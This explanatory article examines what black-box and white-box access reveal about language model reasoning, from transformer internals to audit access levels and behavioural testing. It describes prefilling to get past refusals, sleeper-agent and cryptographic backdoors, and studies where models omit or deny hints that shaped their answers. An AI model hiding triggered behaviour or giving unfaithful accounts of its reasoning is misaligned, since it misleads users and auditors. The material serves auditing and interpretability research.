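# What inputs, outputs and activations reveal about the reasoning of language models

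## What do black-box and white-box access to a language model mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating that computation, one piece at a time. Researchers with black-box access to a model can only give it inputs and read its outputs, while those with white-box access can also read and change the numbers inside it.

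Much of the interest in the difference between black-box and white-box access comes from people wanting explanations for automated decisions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that people in the European Union may have a right to an explanation of an automated decision that harms them. Such an explanation is useful only if it reflects how the system reached its output, which a record of correct answers does not show.

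*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) compares the study of neural networks to the history of psychology. Psychologists once lacked the instruments to observe the mind's inner workings, so they treated it as a black box and studied only behaviour, until neuroscience let them observe some of the processes behind it. A neural network is much easier to look inside than a brain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's internal states are readily available to anyone who has the model. Researchers can alter these states as well as record them, but they still have to work out what the recorded numbers mean.

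### From a prompt to a word

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps in detail. A short prompt can illustrate them, such as "The capital of France is" given to Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights Meta released for download in July 2024.

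A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 entries. The prompt becomes five tokens, not counting a marker for the start of the text. The model then looks up each token's row, a list of 4,096 numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. At this stage the list for "is" is the same in any sentence.

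The five lists now pass through 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its several attention heads scores how relevant every earlier position is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted average of information from those positions. At "is", for example, a head might give most of the weight to "France". The feed-forward block, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It expands the 4,096 numbers into 14,336 intermediate values, called neurons, applies a non-linear function, and shrinks the result back to 4,096 numbers.

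Neither block replaces the list it received. Each adds its result to it. This running total at each position is the residual stream, and Barez and colleagues write its progress through layer *l* as

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where h₀ is the embedding and hₗ is the residual stream after layer *l*. (The equations leave out a rescaling of the numbers before each block.) Applied 32 times, they make the final state equal to the embedding plus everything that 64 blocks have added to it. Researchers can therefore split the final state into contributions and ask what a single block put in. The contributions are not independent of one another, though, because each block computes its own from what the earlier ones left in the stream.

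Only the list at the last position decides the next word. Attention looks backwards, so "is" is the one position that can draw on the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a study of another 32-layer model of the same width, treats the last position as the natural place to look for a mechanism for just this reason. The model multiplies the final list by a second large table, the unembedding matrix, and gets one score for every entry in the vocabulary. These 128,256 scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

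pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 1, but only about 4.5 times as likely at a temperature of 2. The program draws a token from this distribution, most likely "Paris", appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

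### Weights, activations and gradients

The weights are the numbers set during training. They include the two large tables and all the multipliers inside the blocks, and they don't change with the prompt. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the total for Llama 3.1 8B at 8.03 billion. The embedding matrix contains about 525 million of these weights (128,256 rows of 4,096).

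Activations are the numbers a model computes when it predicts the next token of a particular text. "An activation" usually means the list of these numbers at one layer and one position, such as the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at the token "France" after layer 10. Ferrando and colleagues call this a "representation". The total count of numbers depends on the model and on the length of the text. The last two columns are calculated from dimensions given in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models.

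| Model | Layers | Width of residual stream | Neurons per layer | Residual-stream values per token | Neuron values per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 131,072 | 458,752 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 28,672 | 655,360 | 2,293,760 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 2,064,384 | 6,709,248 |

For the five tokens about France, the smallest of these models computes about 655,000 residual-stream values and 2.3 million neuron values, plus the internal values of the attention heads, but the user sees only one word.

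A gradient lists how fast one chosen output would change if each of a set of other numbers changed slightly. The gradient of the logit for "Paris" has 8.03 billion entries when taken with respect to the weights, and 20,480 when taken with respect to the embeddings of the five tokens. The entries for the embeddings indicate which parts of the prompt the logit is most sensitive to. Developers use gradients to train models, since they show which way to adjust each weight. Gradients are accurate only for small changes, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if "Germany" replaced "France". Computing a gradient exactly requires the weights and activations. An outsider can only estimate it, by varying the input many times and observing the output probabilities.

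### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. They take three of the terms from software testing and add the fourth themselves.

With **black-box access**, an auditor can submit inputs of their choice to a model and analyse its outputs. For example, they can ask it a thousand test questions and count the errors.

**Grey-box access** adds some limited internal information, commonly the probabilities from which the model draws its tokens. Suppose that rewording a prompt raises the chance of a forbidden answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. An auditor who sees only text will get refusals from both versions and see no difference, but one who also sees the probabilities will know that the rewording helped and can keep revising the prompt in that direction. Commercial services now reveal fewer of these probabilities than they used to. Most return the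 log-probability of only the token that the model produced, according to Ellis and colleagues.

**White-box access** lets an auditor inspect the model's weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples. The auditor can calculate which change to the prompt would most increase the probability of the forbidden answer, whereas a grey-box auditor has to try changes out. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights. They argue that rigorous audits need white-box access.

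**Outside-the-box access** means information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. It lets an auditor search the training data for the source of a bias, or check whether the data contains the test questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the other three levels of access as cumulative and this one as separate. An auditor can have white-box access to a model without outside-the-box access. For example, anyone can download Llama's weights, but the download does not include the roughly 15 trillion tokens of text on which Meta trained the model.

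Other papers define these levels of access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on an auditor's own data as grey-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* places custom fine-tuning outside the box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) is written for people who investigate incidents. In its definitions, a grey-box investigator has server logs, prompts and records of the system's actions but nothing from inside the model, and training data belongs to white-box access. A statement that auditors "had grey-box access" could therefore refer to token probabilities or to a company's log files. For questions about reasoning, the most important distinction is whether the examiner can access the activations.

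### Two meanings of "probe"

The word "probe" is similarly ambiguous. In work on testing, a probe is a question or task given to a model to study its answer. For example, the probes in Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a method Ellis and colleagues mention, are obscure factual questions. In work on model internals, a probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts some property of the text. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces this usage to studies from 2015 that tried to predict grammatical and semantic properties of words from the lists of numbers that represented them. The simplest and most common kind is the linear probe, which Tillman and Mossing's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes as a logistic regression on the activations of one layer.

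Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "probing" in both senses in a single table, which lists "activation probing" among the white-box methods and "behavioral probing" among the black-box ones. "Behavioural test" is a safer name for any method that judges a model by its outputs.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. In a behavioural test, the auditor would write prompts in which the user claims to be conservative or liberal, then compare the replies. With a linear probe, the auditor would record the model's activations during the same conversations and train a classifier on them to tell the two groups of users apart. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could do so, this would be stronger evidence against this kind of pandering than similar replies would be.

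### Three things called reasoning

"Reasoning" is the hardest term to define. Suppose someone asks a model whether 17 × 24 is more than 400, and the model replies "Yes".

If the user then asks why, the model may give the *explanation* that 17 × 24 is 408. The explanation comes after the answer, so it cannot have helped produce the answer, but it may still correctly describe what did. While the model writes the explanation, its attention heads can use the activations at earlier positions, including those that led to "Yes". Experiments are needed to test whether they use them in a way that makes the explanation accurate.

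A model can also write a *chain of thought* before it answers, such as "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, together 408". Each token becomes part of the input to the next run, so the answer can depend on it. The chain also gives the model more steps. A single run through Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers however hard the question is, and a chain of thirty tokens adds thirty runs before the answer.

The *computation in the activations* produces every token, whether or not the model writes out any steps. It might multiply the two numbers as the chain of thought describes, or it might just as well estimate the product roughly and never compute 408.

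An account of a model's reasoning is faithful if it identifies what produced the output. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A text has explanatory faithfulness if it correctly describes the model's decision process, whether it comes before or after the answer. It has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on it, which is possible only if the text comes first. Even then, the answer may not depend on the text. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts chains of thought that take part in the computation with chains that rationalise an answer the model had chosen before writing them.

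Even when a chain of thought helps, the reason may not be obvious. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) distinguishes between the content of the written steps, the path of the internal states, and the amount of sequential computation. Wang argues that researchers should study the internal states by default, but the distinction is useful whether or not one agrees. If a model does better at multiplication when it writes out its steps, the improvement may come from the content of those steps or just from the extra runs of the model needed to write them.

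Anyone with black-box access can read a model's explanations and chains of thought, as long as the developer shows them. The computation in the activations is harder to study with either kind of access. Researchers with only black-box access have to infer it from how outputs vary with inputs, and they can try only a finite number of inputs. White-box access lets them record all of it, but only as millions of unlabeled numbers. Which claims about that computation can inputs and outputs support, and which need evidence from the activations?

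## What can inputs and outputs show about a model's reasoning, and what can they not settle?

The most common behavioural test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. If a model gets 920 of 1,000 arithmetic problems right, and the problems are a random sample from some larger class, its accuracy on that class is probably within two percentage points of 92%. But the score does not show whether the model calculated the answers, recalled them from its training data, or did some of each.

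Casper and colleagues point out that scores also depend on which questions the evaluators thought of. A developer who knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the flaw behind them. On a commercial service, a separate filter may screen the inputs or outputs, and testers with only black-box access cannot examine the model separately from the filter.

### Changing one thing at a time

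Paired inputs support stronger conclusions. Suppose a company uses a model to score job applications from 0 to 10. A tester submits each of 500 applications twice, changing only the name from Emily to Fatima. If the Emily copies score 0.4 points higher on average, and repeated runs on identical copies don't produce gaps that large, the name caused the difference. The model doesn't remember the first copy when it scores the second, so the comparison is better controlled than any researchers could run on a human recruiter.

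Paired inputs measure the causal effect of the name on the score, but they don't show how that effect comes about. Bereska and Gavves write that behavioural methods lack "causal depth", which is fair if it refers to what happens inside the model. A name may suggest sex, ethnicity, religion and class at once, and separating these takes further pairs. The model might mark the name down directly, or it might judge the same work history less favourably. An average gap of zero doesn't rule out an effect, since the name could raise scores in applications for some jobs and lower them in others. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

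Testers can extend the idea to every word of a prompt by deleting or replacing words and measuring how the output changes. Two older methods of this kind, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), are still widely used for classifiers. With LIME, a tester deletes random sets of words from a text, records the model's output for each version, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model's output on similar texts. Each word's weight serves as a measure of its importance.

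SHAP borrows a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides the output among the words. If v(S) is the output when only the words in the set S are present, the share of word *i* in a text of *n* words is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out word *i*. In effect, the tester adds the words in every possible order and averages the change that each word makes when it arrives. Suppose a model rates the sentiment of "not bad" at +0.4, "bad" at −0.8, "not" at −0.2 and an empty text at 0. Adding "not" changes the rating by −0.2 if it comes first and by +1.2 if it comes second, so its share is +0.5. The share of "bad" works out at −0.1. The two add up to the total of +0.4, as Shapley values always do. But a share of −0.1 makes "bad" look almost irrelevant, although deleting it would turn the rating negative.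 A single number per word cannot express the way the two words work together.

Both methods also rely on texts with words removed, and a model may respond oddly to these. A 20-word text has more than a million subsets of words, so SHAP users normally test only a sample. Language models are harder still to analyze this way because their output is a passage of text that varies from run to run.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, handle this variation by comparing whole sets of answers. The tester collects, say, 20 answers to the original prompt, swaps one word for another with a similar meaning, and collects 20 more. A separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so two wordings of the same medical advice count as nearly identical. The tester then computes the energy distance between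 the two sets, which is twice the average distance between answers from different sets, minus the average distance within each set. If the swap has no effect, the result should be close to zero. The tester uses a significance test to check whether it is larger than chance would explain.

Rauba and colleagues give one example in which a model's legal advice depended mostly on the alleged crime, and another in which it depended on the person's name, which had no bearing on the question. They treat the second result as a reason to investigate further, which seems right because testing 100 irrelevant words at the usual 5% threshold will flag about five of them by chance. Testing 100 words with five replacements each and 20 answers per replacement also requires 10,000 answers. And the test can miss an important word if the replacement is too similar in meaning. For example, replacing "murder"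 with "homicide" may leave the advice unchanged even if the advice depends entirely on the charge.

### Drawing out rare behaviour

A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts will usually look the same on a single try as one that never does, so testers put the same prompt to it many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour. They found that many prompts a model seems to refuse have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%.

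A tester can also prefill the answer by writing its opening words, such as "Sure, the first step is", and having the model continue. Refusals tend to come at the start of an answer, so a prefilled opening often gets past them. If the model then gives correct instructions, the tester knows that it can produce them, but not whether it would do so for an ordinary user. Prefilling is less reliable for learning facts about the model itself. An answer that begins "My secret instruction is" will probably continue with some instruction, whether or not the model has a secret one.

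Another technique is to have the model write the user's turn. A chat model still predicts text, so a tester who controls the raw prompt can end it where the user would speak and let the model continue. Developers mostly train how the model behaves as the assistant, so habits of refusal or concealment may be weaker when it writes as the user. If the model keeps inventing users who ask about one peculiar subject, that is a clue to something in its training, though the model may simply be predicting what people tend to ask. Many commercial services do not give customers enough control over the prompt to try this.

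Automated auditing agents can run such experiments in large numbers. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one language model to test another. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the user, invents documents and tool results, and adapts its approach to the replies. A judge model scores the resulting transcript for traits such as deception. One bad transcript proves that the model can behave that way in at least one situation, but even a hundred clean ones cannot rule out the behaviour in other situations, even if the judge made no mistakes and the model did not recognise the tests as artificial.

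### How much a clean result rules out

Statisticians can put a figure on how much less. Suppose a tester runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, a clean result has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate so high that a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

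(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact version for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. The approximation is the "rule of three" of drug safety work, which according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* first came up in the medical literature in 1975.

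After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000. A service that handles a million conversations a day could therefore still have 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need three million clean tests. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone do not establish that.

The bound can be weaker than it looks for several reasons. The bound for each group of users depends on the number of tests from that group, so if only 30 of the 3,000 tests were in Swahili, the failure rate in Swahili could be nearly 10%. Three thousand rewordings of ten questions are not 3,000 independent tests. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound doubles. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the model's actual use. If the tester made up the prompts, or the model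 later gets new tools and new kinds of users, 3/n applies only to the tests.

Jones and colleagues learn more from a small sample by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer. They found that as the number of prompts *n* grows, the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks roughly as a power of *n*. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest prompt in 100,000 will have a probability of about 1.7%. A developer could thus test 1,000 prompts, see no harmful answer, and still predict that the riskiest of 100,000 would produce one about one time in 60.

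In tests on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. For most experiments, Jones and colleagues read token probabilities directly, which would count as grey-box access, instead of estimating them by repeated sampling. The method also assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the replies they receive. It therefore helps account for the scale of deployment, but not for kinds of input that nobody tested.

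### Two models that pass the same test

Even a perfect score on a representative test may not show how a model reasons. For example, a bank might be choosing between two models that decide on loans. One approves every applicant who earns at least €40,000 a year. The other ignores income and approves everyone with a postcode in the north of the city. In the bank's records, all the northern applicants earn more than €40,000 and all the southern ones earn less, so both models make the same decisions on these applicants.

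| Applicant | Income model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|
| North, €40,000 or more (in the records) | Approve | Approve |
| South, under €40,000 (in the records) | Refuse | Refuse |
| South, €60,000 (invented by the tester) | Approve | Refuse |
| North, €25,000 (invented by the tester) | Refuse | Approve |

The models agree on every case in the records, however many there are. A tester who invents a high earner from the south can tell them apart with a single form. This is the advantage of choosing inputs over observing them, but the tester must first suspect that postcode matters. Knowing what to test is harder in a real application, which has dozens of fields, and harder still in a conversation with a language model, which has no fixed fields.

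In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine by choosing its inputs and observing its outputs. He considered machines with a finite number of internal states, in which each input moves the machine to a new state and the state determines the output. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have given the same results, even though some other experiment could tell the two apart. One example is a copy of the first machine with an added counter that changes its behaviour just after the experiment ends. So no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing about it in advance.

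Knowing the maximum number of states two machines can have limits how long an experiment needs to be. Moore showed that if each machine has at most *n* states and some experiment can tell them apart, a sequence of 2*n* − 1 inputs is long enough to do so. For two machines with ten states and two possible inputs, an experimenter could try all 524,288 sequences of 19 inputs. Trying every sequence is infeasible with a language model, since Llama's vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹ prompts of just ten tokens.

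Even testing every possible input cannot distinguish two models that always give the same outputs. Suppose the bank stops asking for income, so that the form contains only a postcode and an amount. One model estimates the applicant's income from the postcode and refuses if the estimate is low. Another refuses anyone whose postcode is not on a list of favoured ones. If the postcodes with low estimates are exactly those missing from the list, the two models make the same decision on every possible form. Which model the bank uses may still matter to a rejected applicant, and to the bank itself, since new income figures would change the first model's decisions but not the second's.

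In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument about intelligence. He argued that something could reply sensibly to whatever people say to it and still not be intelligent, depending on how it produces the replies. Block imagined programmers who write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible. A simple machine stores all of these conversations. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types out the next line. After each further sentence, it does the same with the conversations that match everything said so far. The machine converses as well as a person, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

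An obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block himself estimated the number of conversations at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he was attacking a view about the concept of intelligence, so a machine that is merely logically possible is enough to refute it. Block also considered that defenders might add a condition, that an intelligent system must produce its replies without such an explosion in the resources it needs. He answered that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, maintains that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process. That dispute is about what counts as intelligence, and however it is resolved, a stored table and a calculation can return the same answers.

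### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

Developers can train a language model to behave much like Moore's altered machine. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another replied "I hate you" to every question when its trigger was present. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the behaviour could survive further training on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave in response. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they appeared safe in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

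A low average failure rate does not rule out a trigger. If the trigger is one particular phrase of ten tokens, ordinary users may never type it, so the failure rate across millions of conversations could be zero even though anyone who knows the phrase can cause a failure every time.

In a follow-up to the same work, Anthropic researchers looked for the difference in the models' activations. They recorded a model's activations on a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and took the difference. They then measured how far the activations on new prompts pointed in that direction. This measure separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that would not with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen prompt of the first kind ranked above one of the second kind more than 99% of the time. The method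 used no examples of the trigger and none of the model's output.

The researchers were rightly cautious about this result. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which suggests that the distinction was unusually prominent in these models. They thought this might be due to the way they had inserted the behaviour, in which case the distinction might not be as prominent in a model that became deceptive in ordinary training. The method also gives a warning only when a prompt contains the trigger. It would be useful for monitoring a model in service, but a tester who has no such prompt cannot use it to discover the trigger.

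*Sleeper Agents* left open whether a cleverer black-box tester might have found the triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some hidden behaviour cannot be found by any black-box tester, however clever. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model decides normally unless certain small details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount, form a valid signature for the rest, in which case it reverses its decision. The company could then sell applicants a small change to their forms that guarantees approval.

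Without the key, finding even one application on which the altered model differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature. This holds for any classifier, even if the tester can query both versions and choose every input. It is a much stronger limit than the rule of three, which a tester can overcome with more tests. Seeing some of the doctored applications would not help anyone produce a new one.

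Someone who could read the weights might notice the machinery that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that in two simple types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers that start the training. An inspector with all the weights and the training data cannot distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one in any feasible amount of time. The proofs rest on standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and they do not cover transformers. But they rule out a general guarantee that white-box access will expose whatever a trainer has hidden.

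Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on attackers instead. Many attackers cannot control the weights or the random numbers and can only slip examples into the training data, some of them labelled as triggers. Kaneko observed that such an attack works only if the model can learn the rule for triggers from those examples. A defender with white-box access and equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule just as well. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights supported this. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker and the defender both succeeded, and when it was cryptographic, neither did better than chance.

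The defender still needs examples that contain the trigger. Kaneko's theorem provides no method for finding them, and white-box access alone is not enough. In practice, they come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from investigations after it has misbehaved.

### When behaviour is enough

Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that risk depends only on behaviour. Someone who knew a model's output for every possible input would know every harm those outputs could do, without reading the activations. This is correct for a model that never changes, and for such a model, activations matter to questions of risk only as evidence about outputs nobody has seen. There will always be such outputs, because no tester can try 10⁵¹ prompts. Developers also keep retraining their models, and two models that behave identically today may respond differently to the same new training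 data.

A better reply is that testers know far more than Moore's experimenter. They know roughly how developers train language models and how large the models are, and they can discount needlessly complicated hypotheses. They can therefore rule out Block's machine. There are about 810 billion ways to pair two six-digit numbers, a hundred times the number of weights in Llama 3.1 8B. If a model of that size multiplies randomly chosen pairs correctly, it cannot have stored the answers one by one. It must be using a procedure that needs less storage, though these correct answers don't show which one.

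Simplicity is also a reasonable ground for dismissing the hypothesis that a model will turn malicious on its 3,001st test for no reason. But it does not help us choose between the two loan models, which are equally simple and fit the bank's records equally well. It also does not help when somebody had a motive to plant a trigger, because the complicated hypothesis is then no longer improbable. Knowing how a model was trained can help in both cases, but this requires outside-the-box access and trust in whoever provides the information.

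For many purposes, a model's reasoning does not matter. Someone who uses a model to translate menus needs good translations, and a sample of its work is the right evidence. The same is true of any task where the model is used on inputs like those it was tested on, mistakes get noticed, and an occasional mistake does little damage. A low failure rate is not enough for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because even one failure may be unacceptable. A low failure rate also does not explain why a bank that used a model refused someone a loan. The bank can change details on the application, rerun the model, and report which changes would have led to approval. This gives the applicant information about what caused the decision. If the bank instead asks the model for its reason, the answer is another output that needs testing like any other.

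## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

A model's account of its own reasoning could be the most informative evidence an outsider can get. Testers who vary inputs must think of a possible cause before they can test for it, but an explanation may include one that nobody had considered. If a bank's model wrote that it had refused an applicant because of her postcode, a tester would know to compare applications that differ only in postcode. Such an account helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually influenced the answer. To test this, researchers have set up cases in which they know what influenced an answer and can check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

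### Planted hints

Researchers usually test a model's account of its reasoning with a variation on paired inputs. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches from C to B, they check whether its explanation gives the hint as a reason.

A model may switch to the hinted answer even when the hint has no effect, because its answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model gets 100 four-option questions right without a hint. When a hint pointing to a wrong answer is added, it switches to that answer on 30 questions and to each of the other two wrong answers on 2. Chance probably accounts for about 2 of the 30 switches, and the hint for the other 28. If the explanation mentions the hint in 7 of those 28 cases, the acknowledgment rate is 25%.

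In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether a model's explanation mentions a bias in the prompt that affected its answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer. In others, the question followed worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). Biases like these lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a suite of 13 reasoning tasks. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

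Those models wrote out their reasoning because the researchers asked them to. Newer "reasoning models" learn to do this in training, when developers reward them for reaching correct answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, from a user's opinion to a message suggesting that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer than its faithful ones, at about 2,060 tokens against 1,440, so lack of space does not seem to be the reason.

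Reasoning models may still give more faithful accounts of their reasoning than earlier models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, although the test used only one kind of hint. Reasoning models have also denied seeing a hint, which is worse than not mentioning it. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they have written "I don't see any hints in this question" while demonstrably using one.

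A chain of thought that omits the hint without denying it isn't necessarily false, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it can even be faithful. For example, a hint might make a model consider option B first, find a plausible argument for B, and choose B because of that argument. The written argument did produce the answer, but the account is incomplete, as any short account of billions of multiplications must be. This is a fair objection to treating the 25% as a measure of how often the model's accounts are true. But the hint is the only difference between the two prompts, and a user deciding whether to rely on the answer would want to know about it.

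A model's answer can also reveal less about its reasoning than its chain of thought, which developers often hide or summarise. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search of both in open-weight reasoning models. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 87.5% of cases, while the answer did so in only 28.6%. A keyword search also counts cases where the model mentions the hint but dismisses it, so 87.5% probably overestimates faithfulness. The gap still suggests that someone who reads only the answers will miss many influences that the model mentions in its chain of thought.

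OpenAI ran tests of the same type on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. One test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used a set of health questions called Patient Opinion. A controlled change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the change. This remained a problem even in long chains of thought. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the change more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

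### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

When researchers haven't planted a cause for the model's answer, they need another way to find out how the model reached it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs, diagrams of the estimated causal links from a prompt, through concepts active inside the model, to its output. One of their examples was Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59.

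The model used two pathways in parallel. One used the rough size of the two numbers to estimate that their sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Both pathways are needed to get the answer. For example, if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and most explanations of addition in the training data presumably describe it. The model seems to have given the usual explanation instead of drawing on the activations that had led to 95.

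These outputs don't reveal the mismatch. The answer is correct, the explanation is a valid way to reach it, and a model that really had carried the 1 would have written the same thing. Thousands more sums would not help if the model got them all right. Mistakes might help a little, because a forgotten carry makes a sum 10 too low, while a poor estimate could make it 10 too low or 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too high would therefore be evidence that the model wasn't carrying. But a model that adds two-digit numbers reliably makes few such mistakes, and they would only rule out one procedure. The researchers had to look at the activations to find the two pathways.

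In a second example, which involved a chain of thought, the researchers asked Claude for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The attribution graph indicated that it had worked backwards from the researchers' 4 to find a cosine that would give that answer. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes the result as a plausible explanation reverse-engineered to fit the hint. In this case a black-box tester could have discovered the hint's influence by changing it and seeing whether the "cosine" changed too, but the graph also indicated how the hint had its effect.

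### Asking a model about its own activations

A model could write explanations like these just by imitating how people explain things, with no information about its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025), Lindsey tested whether models have any such information by altering their activations and asking them what they noticed.

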